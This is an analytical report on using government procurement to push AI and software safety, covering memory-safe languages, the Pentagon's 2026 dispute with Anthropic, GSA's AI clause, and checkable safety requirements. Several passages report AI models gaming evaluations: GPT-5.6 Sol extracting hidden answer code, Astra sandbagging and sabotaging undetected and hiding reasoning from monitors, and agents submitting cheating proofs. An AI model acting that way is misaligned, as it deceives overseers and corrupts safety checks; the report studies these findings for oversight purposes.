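In June 2025 the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidance on memory-safe languages. AdaCore wrote that the guidance highlighted Ada and Rust. *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities*, SoS-VO's summary of the guidance, lists Rust but not Ada. That list gives examples and may be incomplete, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. But the agencies were not promoting Ada as their preferred choice.

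The guidance is a recommendation. The agencies urged organisations to consider whether memory-safe languages were practical for them (NSA, 2025). They said producers of software for national security systems and critical infrastructure should plan for these languages and begin using them. They also advised on making other languages safer where a change was not feasible. The NSA's announcement mentions no waiver, deadline or penalty, so a company that wants to continue in C does not need permission.

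The agencies have avoided some of the Ada mandate's problems by recommending memory safety, a property that many languages share. A company that already writes in Java or C# can follow the advice at almost no cost, and its programmers gain experience they can use elsewhere. But memory safety covers only some of the errors that Ada was designed to catch. A program can be memory-safe and still add a height in feet to a height in metres. Most memory-safe languages also let programmers switch off some protections for particular tasks, as the NSA pointed out in the information sheet that named Ada.

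Old software is the most expensive part of the problem. In a keynote at a security conference, Wallach (2026) cited an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. At that rate, replacing the roughly 37 million lines of C and C++ implied by the department's 1994 inventory would cost about $37 billion. The estimate is crude and some of that code is no longer in use, but the size of the figure shows why few people propose rewriting everything.

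Wallach instead said the usual advice was to rewrite programs a little at a time. Google has been doing this in Rust for several years with sensitive parts of its Android operating system, and has found substantially fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities, though not zero. The NSA and CISA likewise told organisations they could combine new memory-safe code with their existing programs.

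## How much purchasing power the US government has over AI companies

The US government only recommends memory-safe languages, but in 2026 it wrote conditions for AI into its purchasing rules. Its direct purchases from any one leading AI company are probably too small to change how that company builds its main product. It also has powers that depend less on how much it spends, such as excluding a supplier from defence work. In the best-known dispute of 2026, the Pentagon used that power against a company that wanted to keep limits on how the military could use its model.

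### Purchasing as a way to govern AI

Some legal scholars think governments can use their purchases to influence AI without waiting for legislation. Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021), in *Procurement as AI Governance*, called this a form of "soft law", which influences behaviour without the force of a statute. If public buyers ask for transparent and ethical AI, their suppliers have to adapt, and other companies may copy their practices.

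Rubenstein (2021) argued in *Acquiring Ethical AI* that procurement can check government algorithms in ways that other areas of law miss. He proposed reforms at every stage of a purchase, from planning and inviting bids to choosing a supplier and managing the contract. In *The Regulatory Review*, he wrote that the buying process could become a "policymaking space". He thought procurement law couldn't solve every problem, but that any solution would be incomplete without it.

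In *Procurement As Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger were more critical of how governments normally buy software. One of their examples, retold in The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, is a system that a state government bought for criminal sentencing. How such a system should account for gender is an important policy question, but the evidence suggested that the state had left it to the vendor. Mulligan and Bamberger argued that agencies buying such a system are making policy, so they should have to explain their reasoning openly.

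In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government contracts at George Washington University, doubts that the US can govern military AI through its current approach, which she calls "regulation by contract". Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and they lack the public debate and permanence of a statute. Her main example is an agreement that OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated in a few days in early 2026. After public criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a social media post to announce new terms on domestic surveillance. Tillipman attributes the change to an open letter from AI company employees and a user boycott, not to formal legal review.

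She also doubts that a supplier could enforce such terms. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that thinks the government has broken the agreement usually has to keep working and claim money later. Many military AI deals appear to be Other Transaction agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules, so the parties have to negotiate even the procedure for settling disputes. If a model reaches the military through another contractor's product, the model's developer may have no direct agreement covering that use.

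These views are partly compatible. Rubenstein wanted better public rules for purchasing, while Tillipman mostly objects to private deals between an agency and a single supplier. A standard clause that an agency publishes for comment would meet some of her objections, though an agency can withdraw a clause more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The 1990 Ada law showed that even a statute is no guarantee.

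Tillipman (2026) concluded that the more serious failure is that the government cannot get enough transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys complex AI through commercial channels. The Defense Department similarly did not know which projects were using Ada.

### What a $200 million contract can buy

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a two-year prototype agreement with a ceiling of $200 million, according to Tillipman. The Pentagon could therefore spend at most an average of $100 million a year under the agreement, and the actual payments may have been far lower.

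How much this matters to a company depends on its total sales. The table below uses three round numbers for annual sales because revenue figures for AI companies are often unaudited and quickly go out of date. None of the three is an estimate for Anthropic. The table applies the supplier model used earlier for the software market, with a profit margin of 20 percent. In the model, a safer design adds 5 cents of cost per dollar of sales, and maintaining a separate government version costs another $10 million a year.

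| Total annual sales | Government's share | Cost of one safe product | Cost of a separate version | Cost of leaving |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 billion | 10% | $50 million | $15 million | $20 million |
| $10 billion | 1% | $500 million | $15 million | $20 million |
| $50 billion | 0.2% | $2.5 billion | $15 million | $20 million |

In all three rows, the company would make a safer version for the government and keep selling the ordinary one to everyone else. It would lose only $20 million a year in profit by giving up the contract, so it would not spend more than that to keep it. A company with $10 billion in sales would make its whole product safer only if the safer design cost less than 0.2 cents per dollar of sales. At $50 billion in sales, the limit would be 0.04 cents.

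The result also depends on whether the cost of the safer design grows with the company's sales. Suppose the government asks for a safety test that costs $5 million for each new model, and the company releases two models a year. The test costs $10 million a year whether the company sells $1 billion or $50 billion of AI services, and keeping the contract is worth twice that. The cost of complying with the Cobol rule didn't grow with sales either. But if a safeguard makes every answer take 5 percent more computing, its cost grows with the number of customers. The government therefore has a better chance of getting tests, records and documents than of getting a design that makes the model slower or less useful for everyone.

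The government buys more than a single contract shows. Claude also reached classified networks as part of the defence software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, so some federal money may have reached Anthropic indirectly. But even if indirect sales tripled the total to $300 million a year, the government would account for only 3 percent of a $10 billion company's sales, and leaving would cost the company $60 million. Adding up several AI companies' contracts wouldn't change this much, since each company decides based on its own sales.

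Some suppliers offer AI tools to public bodies at little or no cost. In the model, a company that makes no profit on its government sales would lose nothing immediately by leaving, so the threat of lost revenue would not sway it. Such a company presumably wants something else, such as future contracts or employees who get used to its product, and a government can still threaten to withhold those. However, an agency that relies on a nearly free tool may find it hard to demand expensive changes. Public employees can also sometimes start using free tools without the usual purchasing checks, which leaves the government no opportunity to set conditions.

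### Powers that depend less on sales

The terms of federal contracts could matter more than federal spending if other buyers copied them. The Defense Department is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) argues that its requirements can become de facto rules and spread beyond military systems. Ben Dor and Coglianese hoped for this effect, though it would spread bad requirements as easily as good ones.

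So far, state governments don't seem to demand much of AI suppliers. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, analysed 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. Standard terms, such as who pays if something goes wrong, made up 77 percent. Only 5.3 percent concerned transparency, 3 percent cybersecurity, and about 2.4 percent fairness and accountability. That 2.4 percent is about 90 provisions, so more than half of the contracts must have had none on fairness and accountability.

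States may still copy federal terms, but it could take a while. Another set of contracts that the federation looked at lasted seven years on average. If states renewed these at an even rate and added new terms only on renewal, fewer than half of the contracts would contain the new terms after three years. A change to a supplier's standard product would reach other customers much sooner, as happened when companies added the C2 security features to their ordinary operating systems.

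The government also decides which companies may work on classified networks. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer on them, and a company may value that position for its prestige and the contracts it could lead to. But the government depends on the few suppliers it has approved. "They need the AI companies," Tillipman said in Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter. Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that commanders had come to rely heavily on Claude. If Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would have used its legal powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

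This dependence did not last long. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the Pentagon was about to finish replacing Anthropic, about six months after deciding to drop it. The Pentagon could switch even though it was a small customer, because other companies offered comparable models. Competition helps a buyer most when its demand is cheap to meet. At least one supplier will usually agree to remove a restriction, but every supplier may refuse to add an expensive safeguard.

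Exclusion can cost a company far more than a lost contract. If the department designates a company a supply chain risk, it can bar its contractors from using that company's products in their defence work. Suppose a company has $10 billion in annual sales, 5 percent of them to businesses that would drop its product to comply. At a 20 percent profit margin, it would lose $100 million a year in profit from those customers, plus $20 million from its own government contract. The total is six times the loss from the contract alone. The real loss is hard to estimate, partly because it's unclear whether the ban also covers a contractor's ordinary office work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the answer to depend on the case (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

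### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for agencies across the government, spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for AI purchases. It released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. Under the draft, the government would have a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system must not refuse requests because of the supplier's own policies. Suppliers would not have to retrain their models to comply. The clause would override any conflicting commercial terms from the supplier.

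The draft also cited Executive Order 14319, the July 2025 order against "woke AI", and required suppliers to make commercial efforts to ensure that their systems were truthful and nonpartisan. It gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that a system must not favour. A supplier that lost a contract for breaking these principles would have had to pay reasonable costs for removing its system.

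GSA's revised version, published in June, pulled back from the broad licence and gave suppliers a chance to fix a problem before losing a contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA called the issue complex and asked for more comments before taking any further step. It received more than 75. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, including to the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

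GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The table compares it with the March draft. The descriptions of the final text come from FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A large language model is the type of AI behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

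| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Contracts for AI capabilities | Purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Suppliers must use US systems as far as possible |
| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow "unbiased AI principles" | Reasonable efforts to make answers accurate and objective |
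| Cost of removing a system | Supplier pays reasonable costs after breaking the principles | No more than 25 percent of the order |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

Suppliers got much of what they wanted, but the government strengthened its right to suspend a system and kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". The changes are only weak evidence of bargaining power, because some of the objections were good advice. Nvidia had argued that obligations should follow the data, and the final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. A new definition, covering records that could reveal how an agency works from the way it uses AI, also resembles a proposal by Tillipman, who had no product to sell.

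Several parts of the final clause concern safety. A supplier must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. It must provide commercially reasonable means for people to oversee the system and intervene. If the system works through intermediate steps, such as searching for documents, the supplier must make a summary of the recorded steps available. The government may also run its own automated tests.

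These are mostly duties to disclose information, keep records and allow checks. A supplier that weakens a safeguard has to report it, but the duty doesn't require it to restore the safeguard. Most of the work is also the same regardless of how many other customers the supplier has. As with the C2 rating, the government may get wide compliance by asking for relatively little.

The clause could reach many contracts quickly. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, said GSA planned to add it in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts that agencies can order from. But GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations, so the agency can still rescind the clause or change it during formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about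 how the clause would work in practice.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While GSA softened its demands on suppliers, the Pentagon held to a similar one. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that within 180 days any contract for AI services had to allow "any lawful use". He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman interprets as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The company said neither use had ever been part of its Pentagon contracts.

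On 27 February Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. The formal decision followed on 3 March under two laws. Meanwhile, the military was reportedly still using Claude in its operations in Iran.

The government defended the decision on grounds of reliability. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's summary of one of the court rulings, the government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and it considered the software open to manipulation by Anthropic.

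Anthropic replied that it had shown no malicious intent and that an immediate ban was not the only reasonable option. It also argued that the government had denied it a fair chance to respond and was punishing it for speaking publicly about the risks of AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which criticizes the government's position, added that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. By then the government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of Claude, after delivery. Agencies kept using ClaudeGov after the designation, which makes it harder to believe that the risk was urgent.

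In August a federal judge in California rejected the designation under one of the laws and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

Part of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, while the other covers "any person" who might sabotage or manipulate it. The appeals court decided, over one judge's dissent, that the broader wording did not require bad intentions. The two courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. The appeals court's majority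 found that he had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until the court acts, the exclusion from defence contracts can continue, while the California judge's injunction still blocks the other designation.

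OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's statement. It accepted the "any lawful use" standard, but Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the directing of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two limits are close to those Anthropic had refused to drop.

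Anthropic and OpenAI differed mainly on who decides what the limits mean. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI's agreement refers to existing laws and policies, which the government interprets. But OpenAI also runs the model in the cloud and controls its safeguards there, and Tillipman suggests in a related paper that this might restrict the military more than Anthropic's terms would have. She also pointed out that the published terms don't settle what happens if those safeguards block a lawful request.

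The Pentagon therefore won more on the form of the restrictions than on their content, at least on paper. Altman told employees he hoped the government would put up with safeguards that annoyed it in order to get good models, but he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. Anthropic's refusal also had some commercial benefits. The boycott of OpenAI helped Claude reach first place in Apple's App Store, so consumer revenue may have replaced some of what Anthropic lost in government work.

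Whether the Pentagon was using its power against safety depends partly on what safety means. The Defense Department wanted Ada so that software would do what its designers intended, and a model that refuses a lawful order during a battle could get soldiers killed. But a refusal can also protect people from a mistaken or abusive order, which no programming language could do. Anthropic's limits concerned protection against such orders, and the dispute was about whether a supplier should be able to provide it against the customer's wishes.

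Hegseth's memo also stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, which is much closer to Ada's purpose than refusals are. A buyer with these priorities is unlikely to pay more or wait longer for a safer design, whereas the Pentagon of the 1980s wanted the safer language.

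The appeals court's ruling could also discourage other suppliers from adding some safeguards. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, agencies may now be able to exclude a US company just because its restrictions conflict with what the government says it needs. In the earlier example, exclusion would cost a company $120 million a year in profit. If a new safeguard carried a 10 percent risk of exclusion, its expected cost would rise by $12 million a year, more than the $10 million for the safety tests.

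Anthropic still does public-sector work. On 1 December, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, reported that the company had made its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 available to US government customers through Amazon's cloud. Some organisations in an earlier trial had reported finding at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months, though Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed. Public agencies that want the model must first pass Anthropic's verification programme. In this case, the model is valuable enough that the supplier can set conditions for the government.

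## Which safety properties of an AI system a buyer could require and check

Officials could easily check whether a contractor had used Ada, because the rule covered a single design choice, but checking whether the weapon was safe was much harder.

A government that wants safer AI could put three kinds of requirement in its contracts. It could ask for a design, such as a component that engineers have proved correct or a model whose reasoning people can read. It could ask for a measured result, such as a score on a safety test. Or it could ask for a process, such as documentation, an outside audit or an attestation (a signed statement from the supplier). Most of the safety duties in the General Services Administration's 2026 clause concern process.

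### Verified components

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, as NVIDIA does with SPARK. A program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof, so the buyer doesn't have to trust the supplier's mathematicians. Requiring such a proof is the contract term closest to "use Ada", because the buyer can run the checker and get a yes or a no.

The best-known large example of a program proved correct is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with 8,700 lines of C code and roughly 200,000 lines of proof. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the original proof effort at about 20 person-years. At $250,000 per person-year, the proof would cost $5 million, or about $575 per line of C. Even the most expensive military software in Donald Reifer's 1996 figures cost $175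 a line to develop in C, or roughly $350 at today's prices, so proving a program correct could cost more than writing it.

AI is reducing the work of writing proofs. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 52 percent of 660 seL4 theorems, while an earlier attempt with GPT-4 proved 27 percent of a different set. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the harder task of writing both the code and the proofs for 43 software projects. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 27 with a limit of 90 minutes each. No agent completed the ten hardest. The projects were also small. The best agent typically wrote about 65 lines of working code and more than 1,000 lines of proof. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the current success rate is probably higher.

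However, people still have to check that the specification itself is right. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made proofs easier to produce but not easier to trust. The simplest specification of seL4 runs to about 3,000 lines, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). An expert can review that much text, but it takes time. *EconCSLib* (2026) is a collection of almost a million lines of machine-checked economics, with proofs written by AI. For some of the papers it covers, people had not yet done the labor-intensive work of confirming that the formal statements matched the originals.

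All these proofs concern ordinary programs. An AI model is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, and proving things about it is much harder. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this "remains an open problem". A typical task in their competition is to prove that a network for reading handwritten digits gives the same answer when the pixels of one image change slightly. Such a proof covers only that image and its close variants, and doesn't show that the answer is right. Nobody has an equally precise definition of a harmful answer from a chatbot.

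*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes several research programmes that aim for AI systems with guaranteed safety. One idea is to turn some of what a model has learned into ordinary code that engineers can verify. This would work only for some knowledge. A physicist can write down how to steer a rocket, for example, but not exactly how she recognises her mother.

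For now, a buyer can realistically require a verified component alongside the AI, such as a small program that blocks any command outside fixed limits. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a more ambitious version for AI agents, in which "the AI generates, and the checker filters". It also claims that AI is removing the historic cost of formal methods, which is plausible for writing proofs but too optimistic for checking specifications.

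A supplier could technically comply by proving something trivial, such as that the blocking program never crashes, and then advertising the whole system as formally verified. It could also leave the AI a route to the equipment that bypasses the blocking program. The proof itself may not be genuine. In the Vero study, the benchmark's checks rejected the best agent's proofs for cheating on 14 percent of the specifications it failed to prove. Ye and colleagues therefore rejected any proof that relied on assumptions the agent had added, and a buyer would need the same rule.

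### Reasoning that people can read

Many AI models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer. A person or another program can search this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of how well this works. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers.

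Requiring a model to reason in natural language isn't enough to ensure that a buyer can monitor it, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

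OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors. But its standard monitorability tests also showed a decline, according to its technical report, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. Astra still writes a chain of thought, so it would satisfy a contract clause that required only that.

The buyer would have to measure how informative the text is. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers disclose five things:

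- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the model's architecture
- how easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how well the text matches the computation the model actually performed
- what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much better the monitor does with the chain of thought than without it.

Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported some but not all of these. The companies also used different tests, so a buyer could not compare their models directly. In January, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) had recommended standard tests with a concrete score. Without standard tests, a buyer would have to specify its own in the contract.

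A supplier could comply on paper by training its model to write tidy explanations that have little to do with how it reaches its answers. Researchers can test for this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. They can also alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes, or reword it to test whether its exact wording carried hidden information. Each method catches a different problem, so Davies and Bearman want developers to use several.

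A clause that disqualified any model whose reasoning contained alarming statements could make matters worse, because suppliers would have a reason to train those statements away. Davies and Bearman warn that this kind of training can teach a model to hide bad intentions without changing its behaviour.

The cost premium could be very large. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reported that OpenAI had used "looped" processing in part of Astra, which means the model passes its work through the same layers several times without writing anything down in between. Studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing, so a buyer who insisted on the ordinary design might pay for 2 to 10 times as much.

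That range is probably too high for Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleagues replied that they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, and Pachocki thought monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's 2025 research suggested a much lower premium among models of ordinary design. A smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, but slightly less capable when both used the same amount of computing. OpenAI called this loss of ability a "monitorability tax". It had trained each model only once and measured ability only in mathematics, science and coding, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

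Even at the lower estimate, the cost grows with the supplier's sales. Running the monitors also costs money. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's outside work that involves tools, at what it called "significant compute cost".

### Scores on safety tests

A required score seems to avoid these problems because it lets the supplier choose how to reach it, as the Pentagon's 1994 policy on performance specifications would favour. The buyer and supplier still have to agree on what the score means, and a June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how difficult that can be.

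METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wanted to estimate GPT-5.6's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

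The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

A contract might require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 48 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would then need them under two of the three scoring rules, but not under METR's usual one, which counts cheating as failure. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

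The time horizon measures a model's capability, but a buyer would mostly want to know how the model will behave. Tests of behaviour have the same difficulty, and an unscrupulous supplier has more ways to exploit it. The supplier could train the model on tasks like those in the test, choose instructions that produce good behaviour, or test a different version from the one it delivers. The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and warned that if future models misbehaved less in tests, they might have learned to avoid detection.

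This makes Astra's good results hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra, the newer model, may well be safer, but a buyer can't conclude that from the score alone, because the model's reasoning is also less informative to the monitors that help detect misbehaviour.

METR did not publish the cost of its evaluation. A test is mostly a fixed cost for the supplier, but if the supplier has to retrain the model to pass, that could cost far more than the test itself.

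### Signed statements and audits

Process requirements are the easiest to write and the cheapest to meet. The federal government recently tried one for ordinary software. After a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out the president's policies, told agencies to collect attestations in which software producers vouched for their own secure development practices. The law firm Wiley describes this in *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

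Agencies had to obtain a common form, written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, before using certain outside software (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). The standard process took effect across the government in 2024 (Morrison Foerster, *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

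The form was mandatory for less than two years. On 23 January 2026, OMB made it optional in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). OMB called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also said the policy had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own risks and had ignored insecure hardware. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

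OMB gave no figures for the burden and no evidence of whether the form had improved security. Its criticism is still reasonable, because a signature proves only that somebody at the company was willing to sign. But agencies can now set different rules, and Morrison Foerster expects this to create more uncertainty for sellers. The military services' differing waiver rules had a similar effect under the Ada mandate. OMB usefully kept the requirement that agencies maintain a complete inventory of their software and hardware, which the Pentagon never had for Ada.

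An outside audit can show more than a vendor's signature if the auditor has enough access and is free to publish. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

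A government buyer could avoid this by hiring the auditor itself and receiving the full report. Suppliers would probably resist giving access to their most sensitive designs. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has said it would generally share architectural information highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it sees a high risk of leaks. That risk may matter more to a supplier than the auditor's fee.

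### A hypothetical purchase

The following purchase and its prices are hypothetical. A federal agency runs a pumping station that protects a town from floods. The agency wants to buy an AI system that reads river levels and weather forecasts and adjusts the pumps and gates every minute. Better timing would save electricity and reduce flooding, but a bad command could flood the town.

The agency requires a limiter, a small verified program between the AI and the machinery. The limiter passes on a command only if the command falls within fixed limits, and otherwise hands control to the station's existing automatic controller. The AI has no other connection to the equipment. The contractor can use any AI model.

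The National Research Council's five conditions for requiring Ada can be adapted to decide when an agency should require a limiter:

| Condition for requiring Ada | Condition for requiring a limiter |
|---|---|
| It is warfighting software | The AI controls equipment that needs more safety than ordinary commercial AI offers |
| The department directs its maintenance | The agency decides when anyone may change the system |
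| It is critical to the mission or has more than 10,000 lines | A wrong command could do serious harm before an operator could step in |
| No better ready-made solution exists | No existing controller does the job well enough without AI |
| No analysis of life-cycle costs favours another language | No analysis of life-cycle costs, including likely accident damage, favours another safeguard |

The threshold for program size has no useful equivalent here, because a few lines of code can run a very large neural network.

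**The acceptance test.** The agency's engineers first write the limits. If *g* is how far a gate is open, in percent, and *t* is the time in minutes, two of them might be:

0 ≤ *g*(*t*) ≤ 90

|*g*(*t*) − *g*(*t* − 1)| ≤ 5

An agency buying an AI system to control a river gate and pumps could require a limiter, with a formal proof that its code enforces set limits. These could be that the gate never opens more than 90 percent or moves more than 5 percentage points in a minute, and that at least three pumps run whenever the river is above 4 metres. An independent laboratory runs the proof checker on the delivered code and rejects any assumptions that the agency has not approved. Engineers who did not write the limits then review them, since the proof would be just as valid if 4 metres were the wrong level. They also test the sensors, because the limiter cannot detect a false reading.

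The laboratory then runs the whole system through 3,000 simulated floods that the contractor has never seen. To pass, it must avoid a dangerous outcome in all of them. If the true rate of dangerous outcomes were 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent

Passing is therefore good evidence that the rate is lower than that, at least for floods like the simulated ones. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 simulations. The contract fixes the model version, instructions and hardware for the test, and any attempt to exploit the simulator counts as a failure. The laboratory repeats the test whenever the contractor changes the model.

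The ordinary system costs $10 million. The limiter has 2,000 lines of code, and at seL4's rate of about 435 lines per person-year, proving it correct takes 4.6 person-years and costs $1.15 million. That estimate may be high, because a set of limits should be easier to verify than an operating system. Testing costs another $500,000, so the total premium is $1.65 million, or 16.5 percent. If a serious flood would cost $200 million, the limiter and tests pay for themselves by reducing the chance of one over the system's lifetime by just over 0.8 percentage points.

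Every bidder has to meet the same requirement and price it separately. The agency pays the premium from a central safety budget, so the station's manager gains nothing by leaving the requirement out. The premium goes to the engineering company that installs the system. The AI developer doesn't have to change its model, so it matters much less that the agency is one of its smallest customers.

A board of station operators, maintenance staff and an outside engineer decides on exceptions. The project manager has no vote. The board must approve every system before anyone connects it to the pumps, whether or not it has an exception, so a manager can't avoid the rule by never requesting one, as many did with Ada. Inspectors from the agency can see a list of all exceptions. Each exception expires after a year or when the contractor changes the system.

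**What happens on breach.** If the system fails the acceptance test, the agency withholds payment, and the contractor pays for the next test. If the contractor changes the model or the limiter without permission, the agency disconnects the AI immediately and stops paying fees until the system passes again. If the contractor has hidden a failed test, the agency ends the contract and recovers the premium and the cost of a replacement, up to a total of $2.5 million. That limit is 25 percent of the ordinary system's price, the same percentage as the General Services Administration's cap on the cost of removing a system.

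The existing controller runs the station during any dispute. The agency has to keep it working and train staff to use it, because a right to disconnect the AI is no use if the pumps can't run without the AI.
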